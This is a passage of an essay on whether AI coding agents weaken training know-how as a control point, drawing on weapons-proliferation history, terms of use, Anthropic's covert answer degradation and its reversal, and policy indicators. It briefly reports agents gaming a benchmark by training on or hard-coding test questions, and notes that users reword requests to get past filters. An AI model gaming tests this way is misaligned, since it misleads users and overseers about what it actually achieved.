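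Two follow-up tasks would show more than a single score can. In the first, participants would fix a broken training run without AI, which would show how much they had learned. In the second, the novices would apply their recipe to a model several times larger, with the agent still available. This would show whether they realise that they need to test the recipe again, since agents' short-run recipes have already failed in longer runs. No trial will ever give 30 beginners 8,192 GPUs each, so evidence at the largest scale will keep coming from single cases like Mirendil's.

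### What the user still has to bring

Some of what the user has to supply, such as a goal, requires no training experience. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to pretraining, describes a project without a goal. Someone gets 100 GPUs for three months and decides to train a model. The team picks a size arbitrarily and uses whatever data is around, and six months later nobody uses the result, "because nobody ever asked why." An agent makes this mistake easier to make, because it will usually train a model if told to, and a beginner may not know that a few examples in the prompt would have done nearly as well, as they did on most of PostTrainBench.

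A beginner in machine learning also needs an automatic score that measures what she wants the model to do, and she may be the expert on that. A hospital pharmacist who wants a model to flag dangerous drug combinations can write 300 test cases and their answers better than an AI engineer can. Turning them into a fair grading program takes more care, but an agent can write the program and she can check 20 of its grades by hand. The Athanor team needed much more expertise to write its tests for general ability, because general ability is harder to define than one job.

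A beginner's budget limits the size of the project she can attempt. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, one ten-hour PostTrainBench attempt cost about $25, including model fees. The Athanor campaign cost about $11,800, and Mirendil-Base cost under $10 million. Mistakes also cost more on larger projects. A beginner who wastes ten hours on one GPU loses $20 and learns something, while a day's mistake on 8,192 GPUs costs nearly $400,000. On a small project she can afford to fail ten times, so money can substitute for experience.

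The last requirement, and the hardest for a beginner to meet, is the ability to notice a false result. In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark notes that some agents on PostTrainBench downloaded the test questions and used them as training data, or hard-coded them. Without the benchmark's AI judge, a beginner would see a high score and a confident summary.

A person without training experience can protect herself against many misleading results by keeping 50 of her test cases on another computer and never showing them to the AI agent. This takes five minutes to learn. If the model does well on the visible cases and badly on the hidden ones, she can reject it without knowing what went wrong.

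Hidden test cases don't reveal when an agent has wrongly given up on a good method, because the model scores badly on every test. The experts in the shadow evaluations recognised this mistake, but a beginner probably wouldn't. She can ask a second agent to look for a bug, or check whether someone else has published a better result with the same method and model. If nobody has, she has to rely on the agent's judgment of the method.

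## Know-how as a control point

Training a capable model takes chips, data, money and people who know how to do it. Any of these could serve as a control point, a scarce input that a government or company can restrict to limit who gains a capability. Governments already restrict chips through export controls. Know-how is harder to count, but several measures now in use depend on it staying scarce, and AI assistants may be making it less scarce.

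### The argument from weapons programmes

The case for relying on know-how has three premises: skilled people are few, newcomers can't easily copy their skill from documents, and money can't quickly replace it. If all of these are true, a group that has bought the chips still needs years to learn, and governments have that long to notice and respond.

The best-known argument for know-how as a control point concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. Much of the physics is public, but that is explicit knowledge, which the paper defines as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Designers pass on the rest, the tacit knowledge, by working together. If states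 stopped designing weapons for perhaps two generations, it might vanish, and anyone who wanted the bomb would have to reinvent it.

MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which sets out the evidence in full. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, saying the work would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The two sociologists wrote in The Independent that engineering skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics.

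MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers described their computer models as approximations and said they relied on judgment learned from senior colleagues and from tests. Later weapons states knew that a bomb was possible, yet they all seem to have taken longer than the Americans. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan a detailed design, and Pakistan still needed several years to make it work. Iraq spent heavily on computers, furnaces and precision machines from Western companies but had no weapon by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled staff, along with an Israeli air raid that disabled Iraq's reactor.

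They also list weaknesses in their argument. Most of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress the judgment gained from tests. Nearly every country had to make its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone took, and the two decline to estimate a time in months or years from the history. People can also learn some of the skills in a civilian nuclear industry. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, asks how essential such knowledge is. His list of what a state needs includes specialists, but also fissile material, money and institutions that can run a large construction project.

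Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes a similar case about biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) she argued that even a programme with the right information and experts can fail because of how it organises and manages them. Secrecy makes this worse by stopping people from sharing what they know. One of her examples is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that had to produce an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. The staff had samples and extensive protocols but couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work beside them. They then needed three more years of tests to adapt the process to the site.

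Her more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that AI does not remove this barrier. Instructions from an AI model are still explicit knowledge, and a novice can't tell which of them are wrong. Even correct instructions need adapting to local conditions. Some knowledge is spread across a team, with no single member having all of it. George Mason University (2024), introducing a podcast with her, adds her view that new tools require new expertise. The wet-lab trial in which novices with AI did no better than novices with the internet is consistent with her argument, though it tested models from 2025.

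### Where model training differs

Few people have yet kept a very large training run going, because few companies have the machines to practise on. But a project may now need fewer such people, if Mirendil's account of one researcher and a fleet of agents is accurate. The skill needed to train small models is already common enough for universities to teach it.

The analogy with weapons fails most clearly on copying. Pakistan received a weapon design but still had to build the weapon, whereas a group that receives a working training program can run it as often as its budget allows. With the same hardware and settings, it may even get an identical model, as Microsoft AI does when it repeats its own runs. Finished models are even easier to copy because they work as soon as they are downloaded. Testing is also faster, since an engineer with one GPU can test a change to a small model in five minutes,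 while a weapons designer had to wait for a test explosion.

The analogy holds better for large runs on unfamiliar equipment. A team with new chips has to adapt a published recipe, much as the plant in Kazakhstan had to adapt its protocol. Even Microsoft's experts, with direct access to the machines, took days or weeks to trace some failures on their new chips.

Money replaces skill more easily in model training than in nuclear weapons work. Training models is a legal industry, so a company can advertise for engineers and buy help from chip makers and cloud operators. Engineers can learn almost everything they need to build models by working in the AI industry, whereas working in nuclear power provides only part of what a weapons designer needs. A company can also pay for repeated attempts, as in the Athanor campaign, though the agents there worked in an environment that experts had built.

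MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that the line between explicit and tacit knowledge moves as people build skills into machines, so early programmes may be a poor guide to later ones. They also used Iraq to argue that machines bought off the shelf still need skilled users. An AI agent can take over more of the user's work than a furnace can, because it can read an error log and try a repair, while a furnace can't find out why a casting failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's remark about new tools still applies to agents, because users have to know how to set them up, including which harness suits which model.

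Agents also make it less plausible that model training could be uninvented. If every company stopped training models tomorrow, the engineers would gradually retire, but an open-weight model trained on their code and reports would retain much of what they had written down. Somebody could run it decades later, though it would lack whatever the engineers had never recorded, such as the decision to wait out a loss spike.

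Ordinary model builders can ask questions on public forums and hire whom they like, so they avoid the problems of secrecy that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. If a treaty banned some kinds of training, a hidden project would face those problems, and know-how would be scarcer for it than for a company today. An assistant running on the project's own machines would weaken this effect, because the staff could ask it anything without alerting an outsider.

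### Keeping methods and people in

The easiest measure is to leave methods unpublished. Microsoft AI withholds its list of data sources, and Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, saying it could help other developers. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives some support to this policy, because agents that had never read about the SDPO training method didn't find anything as good.

Secrecy protects a method only while everyone who knows it stays silent. Suppose five companies discover the same technique, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it in a given year. The chance that at least one publishes it within a year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and within two years it is 89%. Companies publish to attract staff and customers, and some release their models' parameters, whose layout reveals the architecture even if the accompanying report doesn't. Secrecy also prevents outsiders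 from checking a company's claims.

Limits on hiring and technical help follow more directly from the weapons cases, in which success depended on a visit from experienced people. The United States applied the idea to chipmaking in October 2022, when it restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Much of chipmaking skill lies in handling machines, so keeping experienced people away from a factory withholds skill that it can't get from documents.

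Model training is harder to restrict in this way. Thousands of people in many countries do it for a living, and they can advise a team on another continent through a shared screen. Courts in California, where many AI companies are based, generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Mirendil, for example, hired from several of its larger rivals. Assistants weaken such limits further, because an expert who would once have spent a month working beside a new team can now write an instruction file for its agents, as NVIDIA's engineers did. The file won't cover unexpected problems, but to block this kind of help, authorities would have to stop a few pages of text rather than a person travelling on a visa.

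### Terms of use and national limits

Most people use the strongest assistants under contracts that restrict model building. In its terms for schools, Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. The same clause appears in a May 2026 copy of the company's commercial terms kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts. In a 2025 services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except under a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* and its consumer terms include similar bans.

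Anthropic restricts what customers may use its service for, while OpenAI restricts what they may do with the output. Training code written by an assistant is output, so both bans seem to cover a rival that has an assistant write its pretraining program. Neither clearly covers a hospital that trains a model to check prescriptions.

The meaning of "competing" is unclear for cases between those two. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms was broader. Its ban on competing products included developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which, read literally, could cover a student's spam filter.

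Such terms give a supplier grounds to close an account or sue, and a large firm with a reputation and lawyers will probably take them seriously. A small group can give a false reason for its work. The supplier sees the requests but rarely the finished model, and may never connect the two. Open use is also common. Prime Intellect, which trains its own models, published a detailed account of weeks of optimizer research by Claude Code and Codex. Either Anthropic and OpenAI had approved the work or they didn't regard it as competing.

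The clauses are also poorly suited to protecting public safety because they are aimed at rivals. A company could approve a customer's dangerous model that didn't threaten its sales, and it would have good commercial reasons to block a harmless one that did.

Limits by country or ownership are closer to a security measure. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. This closes a loophole in which a Chinese firm could buy access through a subsidiary in, for example, Singapore. It doesn't control who benefits from a joint project. The Athanor team included researchers from ByteDance, a Chinese company, and from three American universities, and its agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5. A university can hold its own account, and the team made its methods public.

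Country limits also have the least effect in China, where they would matter most, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. A Chinese laboratory that loses access to Claude can use a domestic model instead, with somewhat worse help.

### Refusing training requests

A developer can also make its assistant refuse or weaken help with training. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced in the system card, which describes the model and its safeguards, that it would lower the quality of answers to requests "targeting frontier LLM development". The change "will not be visible to the user", according to the system card passage quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company meant to catch work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training software and AI chip design, according to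 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could weaken an answer by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its parameters.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy after about a day. Lambert, who teaches the course on post-training, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, one of the shadow-evaluation researchers, told Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* that he had seen "uniform disdain" for the policy. Goldman (2026) reported the reversal on 10 June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff"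 in a statement that Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reproduces. It kept the restriction, but users now see a notice when the service passes a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), a well-known programmer, welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but wanted the company to drop such refusals altogether.

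Hiding the limit was meant to make it harder to evade, since a user who sees a refusal can reword the request or split it into smaller ones until the filter allows it. But users who can't see the limit can't trust their results. Epoch AI, testing whether Fable 5 can invent a training method, might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best. A company debugging an ordinary program would have had no way to tell whether a bad suggestion was an ordinary mistake or a result of the limit.

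Under the visible version, a user whose request Anthropic flags still gets competent help from Opus 4.8, which did all the engineering in the shadow evaluations. Fable 5 itself came first in Prime Intellect's August tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, so either the filter allows small-scale optimizer research or Anthropic made an exception.

Requests from small and large training projects are hard to tell apart because the text of a request seldom shows the size of the project. A student with a chatbot codebase and a team with 8,192 GPUs might both ask why their loss jumped at step 4,000. Post-training a small open-weight model for a shop uses much the same code as post-training a rival to Claude. The two projects' programs use the same optimizers and number formats, and the main difference may be a few figures in a configuration file that the user doesn't have to share.

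An agent that can read the whole project has access to more of the work than a chatbot does, but a careful user can give the agent one component at a time. Questions about synchronising thousands of machines are more distinctive of large-scale training, though cloud providers and weather modellers ask some of them too. In Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, the research firm SemiAnalysis complains that Fable 5's filters caught its work on running models on GPUs, not training them.

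Mistakes are hard to avoid when the target is rare. Anthropic's 0.03% comes to 300 requests per million. If 100 requests per million really concerned a rival frontier model and the filter caught 90 of them, the other 210 flags, or 70%, would be mistakes, even though the filter would wrongly flag only about one in 4,800 ordinary requests. The mistakes would fall mostly on people doing legitimate machine-learning work, because their requests look most like the target.

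A developer could monitor accounts over time instead of refusing individual requests. If an account asks over several weeks about filtering trillions of words, fixing a hang on thousands of GPUs, and restarting from a checkpoint, those questions together are much stronger evidence of a large training run than any one of them alone. The developer could then ask the customer about the project or alert a regulator. This would interrupt customers less than refusals would, but the developer would have to keep and study their technical conversations. A group that spreads its work over several accounts or suppliers would be hard to spot.

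### How long open-weight models leave

All of these restrictions apply to assistants that a company runs on its own servers. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no supplier can close an account or read the requests, and they can train most refusals out of it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed assistant becomes good enough today to run some stage of a training project, and its developer blocks a group from using it, the group can expect to download an equivalent in about four months. Mirendil's pretraining project took three and a half months, so a blocked group that matched that pace would finish in about seven and a half months instead of three and a half. That delay could decide a race between frontier companies, but it matters much less to a group that only wants a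 capable model and can be a year behind the frontier.

The estimate describes general ability, and open-weight models may lag by a different amount on training work. Kimi K3 nearly matched Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests, but open-weight agents trailed far behind Opus 5.5 on SINGULARITY-BENCH. The gap therefore seems small when the agent starts from a tuned program with one number to improve, and large when it has to build the system. A user blocked from closed models would mostly lose help with building the system, which is the help a beginner needs most.

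The lag could grow if open-weight developers keep their best models private or closed developers get better at stopping distillation, which Fable 5's safeguards also target. Companies also use new models internally before they sell them, so outsiders may already be further behind than a comparison of public releases suggests. But a government can't count on a longer lag, because it depends on the choices of companies outside its control.

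### Rules that allow only narrow tools

Some proposals would restrict AI systems by type. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes prohibiting systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and encouraging tools that people direct. A coding assistant looks like such a tool, since it works in one field and a person sets its task. But that field includes the software that trains AI systems, so an assistant that governments permit could supply the know-how for building the prohibited systems.

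*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise, though it doesn't discuss such a regime. It describes software engineering as a key component of AI research and notes that products such as Codex and Claude Code are meant to automate it. A regulator who wanted to allow coding tools but forbid tools for AI research would have to separate functions that companies sell in the same product.

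Regulators could allow assistants that answer questions and forbid agents that work for days without supervision. That would preserve much of the skill barrier, because a beginner with a chatbot still has to notice problems herself. But the harness that turns a model into an agent can be very simple, like the plain loop that did well in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Anyone who can download a permitted model could turn it into a forbidden agent with a short program, if the model is good enough to act on its own results.

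Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on biology contains the best reply to this worry. She objects to judging a technology by its effect on a single stage of a project, and writing code is only one stage of training a model. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations fit her objection. As a second safeguard, Aguirre's proposal would limit the computing power that anyone can use for training. If those limits held, a group with an excellent coding tool would still lack the chips to train a prohibited system.

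The reply is weaker if the regime has to last, because better training recipes reduce the computing power a given model needs. If the requirement halved every year, a job that needs 8,192 GPUs today would need 1,024 in three years. Agents already find such savings in small programs, so allowing coding tools could slowly undermine the limit on chips as well as the skill barrier. Regulators would have to lower the limit over time and measure progress to know by how much.

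### What stays scarce

In the short run, assistants affect chips less than any other control point. An agent can make better use of a GPU but can't produce one, and a large cluster needs power, buildings and a supplier, all of which outsiders can see. Nuclear policy has similar priorities. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that control of fissile material had been the most prominent barrier to the spread of weapons, and that know-how would matter most if that control failed. The hardware barrier is lower for AI. At $2 per GPU-hour, 8,192 GPUs cost about $24 million for two months, which a well-funded start-up can raise. A limit aimed only at frontier runs would miss a project like Mirendil's, which the company says cost under $10 million.

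Experience with large clusters is scarce because the clusters are, so a government that limits large clusters also limits the experience.

Agents can search, clean and mix public data, as the Athanor agents did, but they need permission to use private data such as a hospital's records or a company's internal code. For a specialised model, that need for permission may be the strongest barrier, and the data's owner controls it without government help. Private data matters less for a general model, because public data was enough for Mirendil-Base to predict code better than several other base models.

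Judgment may be the least secure of the four. Chan and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two written proposals is easier than deciding what to do after a failed run, but it is part of the same skill. However, agents in the shadow evaluations and in InnovationEval judged their own results badly.

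Developers behave as if know-how still gives them a temporary lead. Anthropic would have had no reason to redact METR's evidence if it thought competitors could work everything out with their own agents. Mirendil also considers the judgment needed to direct agents scarce, though it is building tools for people who lack that judgment.

Nobody seems to have published a credible estimate of how many months of advantage know-how provides. The companies behind the best open-weight models employ plenty of skilled people, so Epoch AI's four-month figure measures how far one group of experts trails another, not how far a group without experts would trail.

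The cases suggest that the delay depends heavily on the project. For post-training a small model in an environment like Athanor's, it may be days or weeks, because a beginner can fail several times and try again. For pretraining a large model on common chips with a published recipe, months seem plausible, since someone has to adapt the recipe and each wrong choice may take weeks to show. A first run on new chips at the largest scale could take a newcomer much longer, but a group attempting that would probably have the money to hire experienced people.

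### What a government could track

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI automates AI research. They designed them to track how fast AI is advancing and whether people can still oversee it, but several would also show whether know-how is losing its value as a control point. The table adds other measures based on gaps in the evidence.

| Indicator | Sign that the skill barrier is falling | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
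|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the novice–expert gap that an assistant closes | It rises, especially with open-weight models | A research institute running a randomised trial | Slow, and the models change before it ends |
| Agents' success in adapting a recipe to a new size, dataset or chip | It approaches that of experts | A public testing body | Needs a lot of computing time |
| Lag of open-weight agents on training tasks | It shrinks | Outside testers | Varies with the harness and the task |
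| Researchers per large training run | It falls while results hold up | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | Omits the people who built the agents' tools |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises | Companies, in confidence | Also rises when runs get bigger |
| Share of compute spent on running agents | It rises | Companies or cloud providers, in confidence | Hard to classify |
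| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster | Companies or outside testers | Agents may not be the cause |
| Capable models from teams with no experienced staff | More of them appear | Outsiders using public sources | Misses secret projects |

Spending shows why no single number is enough. A company that spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on researchers has a compute share of 80%. If agents let it halve its research staff, the share rises to 89%. If it instead spends 50% more on compute and keeps all its researchers, the share rises to 86% without any automation. A government that also knew the headcount could distinguish the two cases.

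Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps only as industry totals. They list compute use and compute's share of spending among the promising metrics, and think outsiders could already estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. Industry totals would protect companies' secrets but would hide a newcomer that had trained a good model with three people, which is the case a government relying on know-how most needs to find. Cloud providers might notice such a customer first, from the number of GPUs it rents.

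Trials with beginners would give the most direct evidence, and the government would need to run them on closed models as soon as those models are released. If the four-month lag between closed and open-weight models holds, results from the best closed agent give early warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. If a trial took six months to organise and publish, its results would come out after a comparable open-weight model.
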